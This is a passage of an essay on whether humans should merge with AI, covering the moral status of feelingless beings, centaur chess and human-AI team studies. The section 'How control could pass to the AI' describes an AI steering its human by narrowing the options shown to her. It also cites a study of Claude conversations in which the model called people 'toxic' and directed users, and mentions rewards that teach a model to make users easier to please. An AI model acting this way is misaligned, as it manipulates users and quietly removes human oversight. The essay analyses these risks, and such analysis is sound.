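Perhaps a being can matter even if its welfare is always zero. In *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell leans towards the view that nothing is good or bad in itself for a Vulcan (a conscious being without feelings) while it remains one, so its welfare is "stuck at zero". Having zero welfare is different from having no welfare at all, just as having an empty bank account is different from having no account. Remaining at zero could be bad for the Vulcan compared with the life it might have had.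 If people could give it feelings, they would have strong reasons to do so for the Vulcan's sake. Giving experience to a zombie, which has none, would be more like bringing a new individual into existence.

Van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, reaches a similar conclusion using the case of a woman he calls Constanze. An illness has left her conscious but stuck at a welfare level of zero, with no pleasure or other good experiences. If doctors could easily cure her, withholding the treatment would clearly wrong her, so she must matter already. He thinks this would be just as true if she had been born that way.

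He also imagines El, who has to stay awake during an operation. Doctors could give her a drug that stops anything from feeling good or bad, or they could take out the parts of her brain that produce such feelings and put them back afterwards. Her experience would be the same either way. It would be absurd to say that she mattered during the first procedure but not during the second. So van der Deijl rejects the idea that moral status depends on the capacity for good and bad experiences. In his view, a conscious being matters because it always has some level of welfare, even if that level is neutral.

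These cases are persuasive about a reversible merger. If surgeons kept the woman's emotional centres in storage, few people would say she didn't matter in the meantime. A permanent merger is a harder case, because Constanze's claim to a cure depends on a cure existing. Van der Deijl can still say that the merged Vulcan has a welfare level of zero, but he has to say the same of the Blob.

Chappell's treatment of zombies also doesn't quite fit the merger. He has in mind a zombie that was never anyone, but the merged zombie developed from a woman with a sister and a past. If surgeons could restore its consciousness, we would naturally say they were doing it for her, just as doctors try to wake a coma patient for the patient's sake. Whether that is right depends on whether she could survive the interruption in consciousness and the new parts.

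### Respect without welfare

Mogensen thinks a being could deserve respect even if it had no welfare. He borrows a distinction from Warren Quinn between two parts of morality. One part is about helping others and not harming them, and it covers animals as well as people. The other is about respecting people's authority to run their own lives, even when they run them badly.

To see whether the second part could apply without the first, Mogensen imagines Artemis, who might be a robot or an alien. She thinks about what to do, makes fairly accurate judgements about what is valuable and acts on them, but she has no emotions. He argues that nothing is good or bad for her, because most theories of welfare require affect in some way. In a December 2025 interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of someone who goes to a long, boring meeting because she has to. That person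 goes on purpose, but she isn't getting what she wants in the sense that makes a life go better. He acknowledges that some theories count knowledge as good for people regardless of how they feel about it, and that a Vulcan could have welfare on those theories.

Mogensen argues that Artemis could be wronged even without welfare. It is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's lentil stew, even if she never notices, the protein does her good, and she avoids meat for moral reasons rather than for her own benefit. It is also seriously wrong to kill people against their wishes, and apparently no less wrong if they are old or depressed than if they are young and happy. So the wrong can't consist mainly in the good experiences they miss. He thinks this explains why it would be wrong to kill any number of Vulcans to give a hamster a treat.

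It is at least plausible that respect for a person's choices doesn't depend on feeling. All the human examples involve people who have welfare, so a critic could say that their choices deserve respect only because they have feelings about them. But the vegan has no feelings about meat she never detects, and the deception still wrongs her.

If Mogensen is right, other people shouldn't deceive the merged Vulcan, take over her plans or shut her down against her will. But she could never ask for help on the ground that it would make her better off. That limits what she could claim, because people have a stronger duty to give a stranger money for food than money for her church, even if the stranger cares more about the church.

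How she merged could matter too. Mogensen stipulates that Artemis's values didn't come from a process that bypassed her control over her own mind, because many philosophers think such a process undermines autonomy. If the woman chose to give up her feelings and then revised her plans by thinking them over, she would probably meet this condition. If the AI installed new priorities in her, we might have less reason to respect her later choices.

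### Whether consciousness is necessary

Mogensen leaves open whether Artemis has to be conscious. On one leading theory of consciousness, information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the mind. A mind that couldn't bring its reasons together in this way might not be able to govern itself. If so, an autonomous being would have to be conscious. He also suggests that the experience of seeing snow is part of what justifies believing that it has snowed. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, can guess correctly about things they don't consciously see, but they don't seem justified in believing those things are there. If that is right, the merged zombie might not be rational enough to be autonomous.

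In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, Shepherd argues that zombies could matter morally. He finds the prospect of changing from a human into a Vulcan "chilling", but he also finds it hard to deny that a Vulcan's mental life has value, and he looks for something to explain that value. The richness of her experience may not explain it, because an experience of slight brightness seems to have no value by itself, and it isn't clear why adding more such experiences would produce any.

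A better explanation, he thinks, is that consciousness puts a Vulcan in direct contact with valuable things. But a zombie could also know that self-sacrifice is noble and plan accordingly. If being an agent with plans and ambitions is enough to matter, a zombie seems to qualify too. The philosopher Luke Roelofs has objected that sympathy for zombies rests on a mistake, because they claim to have feelings they don't have. Shepherd replies that zombified Vulcans ask others to consider their goals, not their feelings. The merged zombie is a being of this kind, and Shepherd is "very tempted" to say that such beings deserve moral consideration.

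Philosophers' intuitions conflict on whether a being without feeling would matter, so they don't settle the question. Shelly Kagan describes a scientist who is about to cut open a small robot while its mother begs for its life. Kagan has no doubt that this would be wrong, even though neither robot is sentient. Uriah Kriegel thinks anyone who believes that cutting open such a collection of metal plates would harm it is seriously confused. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, also argues that welfare requires consciousness, against Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that AI agents could have welfare without it.

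Smithies and Shepherd agree that it is hard to give Vulcans moral status while denying it to zombies. Smithies denies it to both, while Shepherd is inclined to grant it to both. Anyone who is surer that Vulcans matter than that zombies don't should find Shepherd's view more attractive. Chalmers can hold that Vulcans matter and zombies don't, but he can explain the difference only speculatively. That is a weakness, though perhaps not a decisive one, since every theory of what matters has to leave something unexplained.

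### What follows from having no emotion

The table applies these views to the two merged beings. Most of the philosophers had in mind beings that never had feelings, so the last column extends their views to a woman who had a reasonably happy life before she merged.

| Merged being | View | Moral status | Welfare | Is becoming it a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan | Chalmers | Full | Yes | Yes, her life is poorer |
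| Vulcan | Smithies | None | None | Yes, she loses all welfare |
| Vulcan | Shepherd | Probably some | Left open | Yes, a chilling prospect |
| Vulcan | Mogensen | Yes, if autonomous | None | Yes, she loses all welfare |
| Vulcan | Chappell | Yes | Zero | Yes, compared with her old life |
| Zombie | Chalmers | Probably none | Probably none | Yes, she loses all experience |
| Zombie | Smithies | None | None | Yes, she loses all welfare |
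| Zombie | Shepherd | Perhaps some | Left open | Yes, she loses all experience |
| Zombie | Mogensen | Left open | None | Yes, she loses all welfare |
| Zombie | Chappell | None | None | Yes, she loses all experience |

The claim that a merged being without feeling would be impoverished is well supported, since every view counts the end of feeling as a loss for someone with a happy life. It might not be a loss for everyone, because a man in constant, untreatable agony could be better off feeling nothing.

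The claim that such a being wouldn't be a person has much less support. Even Smithies, who denies that Vulcans matter for their own sake, allows that they can perceive and think. On his view, the merged Vulcan could be a person, in the sense of a being that reasons and knows who it is, and still have no moral status. People who use "person" to mean "someone who matters" would need Smithies's whole argument, including its disputed theory of desire, to deny that the Vulcan is a person. They have a stronger case against the merged zombie, because several of these philosophers think consciousness is necessary for moral status.

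None of these arguments supports the claim that the merged being would be a copy of the AI. Two minds that can't feel aren't copies of each other, any more than two people who can't hear are. Whether the woman duplicates the AI depends on her memories, abilities and aims, and she could have distinctive ones without feeling anything about them. If the AI were a conscious thinker without affect, it would also have full moral status on Chalmers's view, so being like it wouldn't make her matter less.

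## What human abilities would add to a far more capable system

The merged woman could be a person, and matter as much as anyone, without helping the AI. According to the poorer-copy argument, she wouldn't help, because her intellect would duplicate the AI's and her feelings would be an added burden. This is a claim about performance, and people have been testing similar claims since computers became good at chess.

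On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander bases his case against merging on chess, where he says humans stopped adding anything to computer play about ten years after Deep Blue's 1997 victory. He also points out that people have never merged with their tools. For example, surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants that.

The point about swords is weak, because people accept pacemakers and cochlear implants, which work better inside the body. The chess argument is stronger.

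In a June 2026 post, the OpenAI staff member known as roon raised a different problem, asking what a slow brain would do among fast machinery. Even someone good at her part of the work could delay everything else.

### How long humans helped at chess

Chess players call a team of a human and a computer a centaur. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments were open to humans, computers and centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a centaur consistently came first, even though chess programs were already better than any human.

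The centaurs' advantage was small. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan used a later program to grade performances from those tournaments and a roughly equal number by computers playing alone. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the moves the program rated highest. But when he ranked performances by average error size, freestyle players did slightly worse than the computers.

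Centaurs were still ahead in 2014. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reports that after 18 rounds of a tournament he directed, they led programs playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5. By the usual Elo formula, that is an advantage of:

400 × log₁₀(53.5 ÷ 42.5) ≈ 40 rating points

Some of this came from luck, since the centaurs had the white pieces, which move first, in 54 of the 96 games. Nickel thought the humans helped by choosing between programs that disagreed, deciding which lines deserved a longer look and aiming for positions that the opposing program handled badly. They also hurt their results by making mistakes in operating the programs and using up time. One player missed a winning attack because he trusted several programs that rated it as a draw. In a later test, one program found the win in three minutes.

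Chess skill may not have decided who won. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) lists Anson Williams as the winner. A reader's comment under the interview in Nastasio's *Talking modern correspondence chess* (2018) puts Williams's own rating at about 1600, which is ordinary for a club player. If that is right, he won by managing the programs well.

By 2017 the advantage had almost gone. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion of that year's freestyle tournament, a player called Ozymandias still thought a centaur was stronger than a program, but called the gap between the best of each "negligible". That December, researchers at DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess in a day and beaten a world-champion program. The economics blog Marginal Revolution concluded in *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) that the human "now adds absolutely nothing".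 Some centaur players disagreed. Wolff Morrow, a leading American player, told Nastasio in 2018 that AlphaZero would not beat him if he had his own engine and plenty of time.

Alexander's estimate of ten years is too low if the count starts with Deep Blue, since centaurs were still ahead 17 years later. It is about right if the count starts around 2005, when programs on ordinary computers began to beat the best humans decisively. The writer Gwern, quoted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), also says that the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade. He thinks it lasted a year at most in Go.

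### A game with a ceiling

Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program they like, is where humans continued longest to improve on the play of chess programs. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how he used to beat opponents who had the same software. In one game, the programs of the time recommended castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a winning endgame that was too far ahead for the programs to calculate. He says that programs based on neural networks have made such wins very rare. In the world final, he won only two more games than he lost, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

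In the next final, 126 of the 136 games were draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). The other ten had winners only because one player, a former world champion, died. Ten people now share the title. In the final after that, 54 per cent of the games had finished by August 2026, and all of them were draws, according to Tani's 2026 report.

These draws weaken the lesson that Alexander takes from chess. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most strong players believe, a centaur and a program that both play almost perfectly will draw whatever the human does. The human then adds nothing because the program's play leaves almost no room for improvement. Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, calls it a fantasy that anyone could hold a correspondence grandmaster to a draw just by running a program on a laptop, and challenges people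 who believe it to try. Nobody has found a limit on performance in science and engineering, so a human partner might remain useful there for longer.

A commenter on avturchin's post makes a related objection, that chess and Go have limited options and no hidden information, unlike most of what people do. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had been willing to generalise from chess while human-computer teams were winning. That is a fair criticism of Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't show that results from chess apply to most other activities.

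Shoresh and Loewenstein ran simulations to find out why a weaker partner stops helping. They paired Maia, a chess program trained to copy the moves of strong amateurs, with Leela, which learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed, a third program, the "manager", chose between their moves. They scored the team by the share of available points it won against another chess program.

| Who played | Score when the partners were about equal |
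|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team with a chess expert as manager | up to 50% |
| Team with a manager trained on the results of games | 54% |
| Team with an "oracle" that could simulate the opponent | 80% |

They then gave Maia much stronger partners. The expert and the trained manager soon did no better than the stronger partner alone, but the oracle still did better. Maia still suggested a few moves that were better than its partner's, and they mattered a lot, but no realistic manager could identify them. A superintelligent AI might have the same trouble with a human. Some of her ideas could be better than its own, but finding them might take more effort than they were worth.

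### Humans and AI on other tasks

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest early review of human-AI teams, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, teams did better than humans alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

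The average combines two very different results. When the human was better than the AI, the team beat the human by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. With the same set-up but fake hotel reviews to spot, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

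In nearly all of these experiments, the human made the final decision. A merged system could avoid some of the losses by letting the AI decide how much weight to give the human's judgment, though the AI would need to do this better than the managers in the chess simulations did.

Most of the AI in that review was of an older kind that couldn't write or converse. The same three researchers have since built a review that covers only generative AI and that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results from 420 papers as of October. Teams of humans and AI again beat humans alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, teams still did worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

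The same pattern appears in medicine. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had the model missed most of the improvement it could have given them.

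In *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial with 70 clinicians, better teamwork closed much of that gap. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 when it went second, compared with 75 using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90. The trial therefore gives no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI, though it doesn't prove that they made it worse, because the difference between the AI and the teams wasn't statistically significant.

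People still improve the results of some AI systems. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5 per cent right, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 71 per cent. People who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either. They also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. The people who gained most from the AI were better at working out what information it had, and this skill was partly separate from how well they did alone.

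Conversation seems to have been important. In an older experiment that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI and couldn't ask it anything. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people alone. The apparent benefit of conversation is mildly encouraging for a merger, which would allow much closer exchange than a chat window. But GPT-4o got 29 per cent of the questions wrong, which left plenty of room for people to help. A superintelligent system would leave much less, and its user would nearly always be in the position of the people judging hotel reviews.

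### A slow part in a fast machine

Roon's question has a fairly exact answer if the AI has to wait for the human. Take a job made up of many equal steps. A fraction *h* of them must pass through a human, and a machine that is *k* times faster does the rest. If the steps happen one after another, the whole system is faster than a human working alone by a factor of:

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If the machine is 1,000 times faster and 1 per cent of the steps pass through the human, the result is:

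1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 91

The system runs about 91 times faster than the human, not 1,000 times, because it spends 91 per cent of its time waiting for her. Building a faster machine would therefore hardly increase the overall speed.

| Share of steps through the human | Machine 1,000 times faster | Machine 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 |
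| 0.01% | 909 | 9,901 |

If the human performs 1 per cent of the steps, the combined system will always be less than 100 times as fast as she is alone, however fast the machine becomes. When the machine is 1,000 times faster than she is, she would have to make each finished job about 11 times as valuable as it would be without her to justify the wait. She could do that by preventing a disaster, but not by improving the wording.

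The formula assumes that the machine does nothing while it waits for the human. A well-designed system would work on other jobs in the meantime, so the human would delay only the jobs that needed her. The system could also consult her rarely. If it stopped all work for one minute a day to do so, it would lose less than 0.1 per cent of its working time. People may express only about 10 bits per second, but a few bits can be enough for an important decision.

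An uploaded human, or one whose brain had faster artificial parts, could in principle think as fast as the AI. So roon's question is strongest as an objection to mergers that keep the biological brain, where survival is also least in doubt. Speeding up the human would remove the delay but wouldn't improve her ideas.

### Trading with a weaker partner

Someone can be worse than her partner at everything and still be worth working with. The economist David Ricardo explained why in 1817, using the example of trade between England and Portugal. Comparative advantage, as the idea is called, depends on what each side gives up to do a job, not on who does it better.

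Suppose an AI with a robot body can write 1,000 reports or inspect ten houses in an hour, while a person can write one report or inspect one house.

| | Reports per hour | Inspections per hour | What one inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 10 | 100 reports |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 report |

The AI is better than the person at both inspecting houses and writing reports. But inspecting a house takes it six minutes, in which it could write 100 reports. If it gives her 20 reports to inspect the house instead, it comes out 80 ahead. She gets 20 reports for an hour in which she could have written only one. Any rate between 1 and 100 reports per house leaves both of them better off, and if the AI gets faster at writing, it can offer her more.

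This is the best economic reason to think a much weaker partner could be useful, but it may not help someone who wants to merge.

One problem is upkeep. Ricardo's Portuguese winemakers fed themselves, but a brain inside a merged system needs a living body or a substitute for one, and hardware to translate between the brain and the AI. If these use resources that could otherwise produce 150 reports an hour, the system saves 100 reports on each inspection but still has a net loss of 50 from keeping her.

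The AI may also be able to copy itself, whereas Ricardo assumed that each country had a fixed number of workers. If a second copy with its own robot costs 40 reports an hour to run and inspects ten houses an hour, each inspection costs 4 reports. The AI then has no reason to pay the person more than 4 reports per inspection, and if she needs 5 to live on, no price suits them both. Something like this happened to working horses. There was still work for them after tractors and lorries arrived, but it was often worth less than their feed.

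A person inside the system could also slow it down. In the example, the AI goes on writing while the person inspects the house. If the two formed one mind, the AI might need her result before it could continue. It would then write 1,000 fewer reports during the hour it waited, when doing the inspection itself would have meant only 100 fewer. As a component, she would also lose a trader's ability to refuse a bad offer and go home.

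Even when comparative advantage works, it gives the AI a reason to hire people, not to merge with them. Consistent with this, Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that human-AI teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. The finding is only a correlation, but independent partners can divide up work this way without sharing a mind.

### Mistakes the AI doesn't make

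A human might still offer something other than labour. For example, she might make different mistakes from the AI and so be able to catch some of its mistakes.

Suppose an AI answers 99 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 90 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 questions, they will disagree about 108 times on average. The AI will be right in about 99 of these cases and the person in about 9. By rechecking the 108 disputed answers, the AI could find about 9 of the 10 mistakes it makes on average, though it would do worse if it simply adopted the person's answer each time.

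Her help becomes less valuable as the AI improves. If the AI makes one mistake in 10,000 questions, she and the AI will disagree about 1,000 times, and only about one of those disagreements will point to a mistake by the AI. Checking the disputed answers would still be about nine times as effective as rechecking answers at random, but the AI would have to look through more than 1,000 false alarms for each error it found.

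Another machine that makes different mistakes could also check a superintelligence's work. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes a chess game between two programs, Stockfish and Leela, in which Stockfish wrongly rated its position as winning. Human players could easily see that Leela had built a fortress, a position the stronger side can't break into, but Leela had detected it too. Comparing the two programs' assessments could have exposed Stockfish's mistake without a human player's help. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that combines up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy, and switches between them when one gets stuck. The system makes the choice between programs that humans used to make, and it played better than AlphaZero alone.

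People may catch mistakes that AI systems all miss, because those systems often learn from similar data by similar methods and could share a blind spot. That would be a reason to keep people as independent checkers, but merging would make them worse at checking, since someone who thinks with the AI will tend to pick up its mistakes.

### First-hand experience

A human also knows what it is like to taste coffee or lose a parent. The philosopher Frank Jackson argued in 1982 that description cannot replace this knowledge. He imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something new. If Jackson's argument works, a superintelligence that had never felt grief might know every scientific fact about it and still not know what it is like.

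It is less clear that the AI would perform any worse. Before she saw red, Mary could predict what people would say about a tomato, which wavelengths it reflects and how their brains would respond. David Lewis argued that she gains abilities, such as the ability to imagine red, and not a new fact. An AI with no use for imagining red could do without that ability.

Whether the AI could have such experiences without merging depends on whether machines can be conscious. If they can, it could build its own senses, and perhaps its own feelings, and wouldn't need hers. If they can't, the system could contain experience only by joining with a conscious being, and this is the one contribution for which a merger might be necessary. But the experience would occur only in the living part of the system. The artificial part would receive signals about it, much as it would from an implant or a conversation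 with someone who had never merged.

So first-hand experience gives the human a better reason than it gives the AI to want a particular kind of merger. Such experience could make the merged being's life richer without improving its results.

Practical know-how is easier to get without merging with a person. A nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. An AI could learn much of this skill by watching thousands of nurses and seeing what happened to their patients, or by giving a robot similar practice. It might learn faster from recordings of the nurses' brains, but recording a nurse's brain doesn't make her part of the AI.

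### Knowing what people want

An AI that works for people needs to know what they want, and each person has evidence about this that nobody else has. For example, a person can notice that a plan makes her uneasy before she has said or done anything. If the AI were connected to her closely enough, it could detect that unease too, and might avoid a mistake that no survey would have revealed.

Most of this information is available without a merger. The AI could ask people, watch what they choose, let them try things and change their minds, and recruit volunteers to wear sensors. These methods can reach many people. A random sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate the share of a population that favours a proposal to within about 3 percentage points. A single merged person would reveal very little about how much other people differ from her, however well the AI understood her.

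A woman who merged with an AI would become a less reliable guide to what human beings want. People often find out what they want by living with the results of their choices, and her life would now be very different from theirs. She might no longer need sleep or fear old age, and if the merger dulled her feelings, she might stop seeing why other people cared so much about theirs. The AI could learn from her memories what she had wanted before, but those would go out of date. To keep learning what human beings want, it would need to stay in touch with people who hadn't merged.

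## Whose aims would direct the merged system, and whether the human part would be kept

A woman who adds no ability to an AI might still supply its goals. If the merged system gets its goals from her emotions, which are a burden according to the poorer-copy argument, removing them would leave it with no reason to use its enormous power.

Musk sketched this reply when he called humans a possible "source of will" and suggested that an AI might work to keep the human limbic system happy. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman objected that people also want to relieve suffering, and Musk granted that some do. Musk added "higher level goals," such as understanding the universe, which he hopes will also interest the AI. That hope weakens his case, because an AI that took an interest in the universe by itself wouldn't need a limbic system to give it a purpose.

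Making the limbic system happy is also a dangerous goal if the AI takes it literally, since the easiest way to do it would be to stimulate the brain's reward circuits directly. The woman's worry about her sister gives the system a worthwhile goal only if the AI tries to help the sister rather than just stop the worry.

AI agents already pursue goals without human emotions, so a merged system that lacked the human's emotions would still have aims, though they might not be human ones. People care a great deal about whether those aims are human, but an AI that already has other aims gains nothing by taking on the human's. The reply therefore gives humans, but not the AI, a reason to want a merger.

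### Merging as a way to align AI

Some supporters of merging hope it would achieve "alignment", the term researchers use for making an AI pursue what people want. In 2020 Musk said Neuralink could help to bring about a future controlled by the "combined will of the people of Earth", according to CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People”* (2020). He has since tied this to bandwidth. Muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis* quotes him as saying that people could "better align collective human will with AI" if they could communicate much faster. If people communicate too slowly, an AI will have trouble finding out what they want.

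Strad, a technology worker who posted an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, hopes that "anchoring a superintelligence to our own thought processes and desires" might instil human values more firmly than programming them in, because the AI would be part of us. Strad also asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give anyone control of it, but doesn't answer. At worst, Strad thinks, people might at least feel they were "along for the ride", though that feeling wouldn't give them control.

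Both hopes depend on the AI caring about what it learns. It would learn more about a person's wishes through a faster connection, but it could understand those wishes without caring about them, as a swindler does with his victims. Musk now sounds less hopeful about human control. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that he doubted humans would still be in charge in ten years, according to a summary by SmokingJoe (2026) in *Elon Musk on AI*.

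It is also unclear how one person's implant could convey a collective will. In *The Nation*, Torres predicts that the technology's owners will never let the masses merge with AI. That may be too pessimistic, but if only a few people merged, their AIs would at best be aligned with those few.

Helm-Burger makes the most direct objections to merging, in *Digital humans vs merge with AI?*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong. He compares merging with creating a "digital human", a brain emulation that has to obey the rules of biology. A digital human could run fast and copy itself, but it could add neurons only as a living brain does. A merged system has no such limit, and the easiest way to make it more powerful is to expand the AI. If the two parts started out equal and the AI part doubled every year, the human share of the system would fall from a half to about a thousandth in ten years.

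A small human part can still govern the merged system, as a constitution governs a state. But Helm-Burger expects unregulated merging to become a race for power, in which many people try many kinds of hybrid and some of the hybrids succeed. A hybrid could become powerful without upholding human values. He wouldn't trust "some non-zero human element" to make a hybrid safe, even if the person was trustworthy at the start, because human good behaviour is fragile and nobody has tested it under such conditions.

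Helm-Burger would allow closely connected human-AI teams to do useful research under strict precautions. He would have people without AI enhancements check the teams' findings, and would prevent the teams from spreading, acquiring resources or modifying themselves. His partner in the dialogue would also have the human members regularly disconnect and take long breaks. These rules are sensible, but Helm-Burger wants much the same ones for AI alone, and if a hybrid needs them too, adding a human hasn't solved the alignment problem.

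### How control could pass to the AI

Suppose the merged woman has the last word on every decision. The AI could still come to direct the system without ever disobeying her.

It could do so through the options it offers. If 1,000 plans are possible and the AI shows her three, the work of selection divides like this:

- The AI cuts 1,000 plans to three: log₂(1,000 ÷ 3) ≈ 8.4 bits
- She picks one of the three: log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 bits

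The AI has made about 84 per cent of the selection, though she made the final choice. On Damasio's account, her emotions would have done much of this narrowing. The narrowing does no harm if the AI drops the plans she would have dropped, but she can't tell whether it has without looking at the 997 it dropped.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of such problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In some conversations, Claude declared people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about them, without asking what the user cared about. Someone who accepts that her partner is toxic and asks how to leave is no longer considering whether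 to stay.

An AI that predicts what a person wants can also change what she wants, even without intending to. If its training rewards it for pleasing her, it may learn to make her easier to please. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. The users' ratings may partly reflect a real wish to defer to the AI, which some people would defend as their right. But given these ratings, a person's satisfaction is weak evidence that she is still in control.

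She could also approve things she can't check. Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, across 50 or more exchanges, and appeared to send them almost unchanged. Others told it "you know better than me" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". A romantic message is about as easy to check as anything an AI produces. A superintelligence's plans would be much harder to check, and its user would have better reasons to trust it.

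Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious potential to distort someone's view of reality, came up in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But at one in 1,000, a merged person who consulted her AI 1,000 times a day would have about one such exchange daily. This is only an illustration, because a passing thought is different from a conversation and some people are far more vulnerable than others. The researchers also usually saw only the potential for harm, not what people did afterwards.

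People can hand a task to a machine without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. Those people still decide where to go. By this standard, the woman could give up arithmetic, planning and most of her memory without losing control of her life, as long as she could still work out what mattered to her.

### Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

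A person who merges with AI might have to give up more than she wanted in order to compete. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes an imagined world of uploads that can copy themselves. Engineers learn to separate a mind into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload that needs to do its accounts rents an arithmetic module, and later a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it hires an "executive-module", which scans its goals and manages its life. Uploads that still do everything themselves enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

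The economy could end up far richer and cleverer than today's, with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom says this would be, in a sense, an "uninhabited society". He thinks such a world would be worthless because nobody would be there to benefit from it. He does not object to silicon minds as such, because he thinks what a mind runs on makes no fundamental moral difference.

The scenario needs several things to be true:

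- Mental functions have to work well when separated and recombined. They might not. A mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module so closely that the most efficient package is roughly a human mind. A post on Kaj Sotala's blog, *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), lists an inability to outsource thought among the things that could prevent this outcome.
- The most efficient combinations have to lack consciousness. If any sufficiently integrated thinking system is conscious, new kinds of mind would replace human ones, but the world wouldn't be empty.
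- Competition has to be harsh. Bostrom thinks it could be, because uploads might double their numbers in days, and unlimited copying would drive incomes down to the bare minimum.
- Nobody manages to change the rules of the competition.

Bostrom argues only that past progress is no reason to trust evolution with the future, not that all this will happen. He also considers whether showing off could preserve consciousness. People dance and joke partly to display their qualities, and future minds might do the same, but an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make such displays unnecessary.

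In a companion scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. Helm-Burger describes how a digital worker under pressure might get there willingly. She makes herself care a little more about work, which leaves her caring less about everything else, so she has fewer objections to the next adjustment. This scenario seems easier to reach than the first because it doesn't require minds to split into modules.

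Bostrom distinguishes between dying out and merely falling behind. Suppose outsourcers and conscious holdouts start with equal wealth, and the outsourcers' wealth grows by 3 per cent a year while the holdouts' grows by 2. After 500 years, the holdouts' share of all wealth is:

1 ÷ (1 + (1.03 ÷ 1.02)⁵⁰⁰) ≈ 0.0075, or about 0.75 per cent

The holdouts are also about 20,000 times richer than when they began. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the outsourcers would have used up resources that conscious beings could have enjoyed, though many of the holdouts might disagree. The main danger to the holdouts is that the outsourcers, who own more than 99 per cent of the wealth, might take the rest.

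He considers four remedies:

- Stopping such minds from ever arising would mean freezing society, since learning and enhancement change people in unpredictable ways. Some people alive today would also happily outsource everything.
- Leaving the matter to the market would fail if the outsourcers stole from the holdouts or the holdouts' own values drifted. Everyone might also want conscious minds to exist in the far future but leave others to pay for them.
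- Banning outsourcing would work but waste its benefits.
- Taxing outsourcing and subsidising conscious minds would keep most of the benefits, so Bostrom prefers it.

A country that taxed outsourcing would lose ground to one that didn't, so Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could make the policy last. It could be a democratic world government, or even a moral code that everyone shared and enforced. He admits that creating one might increase the risk of permanent global oppression.

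### Gradual disempowerment

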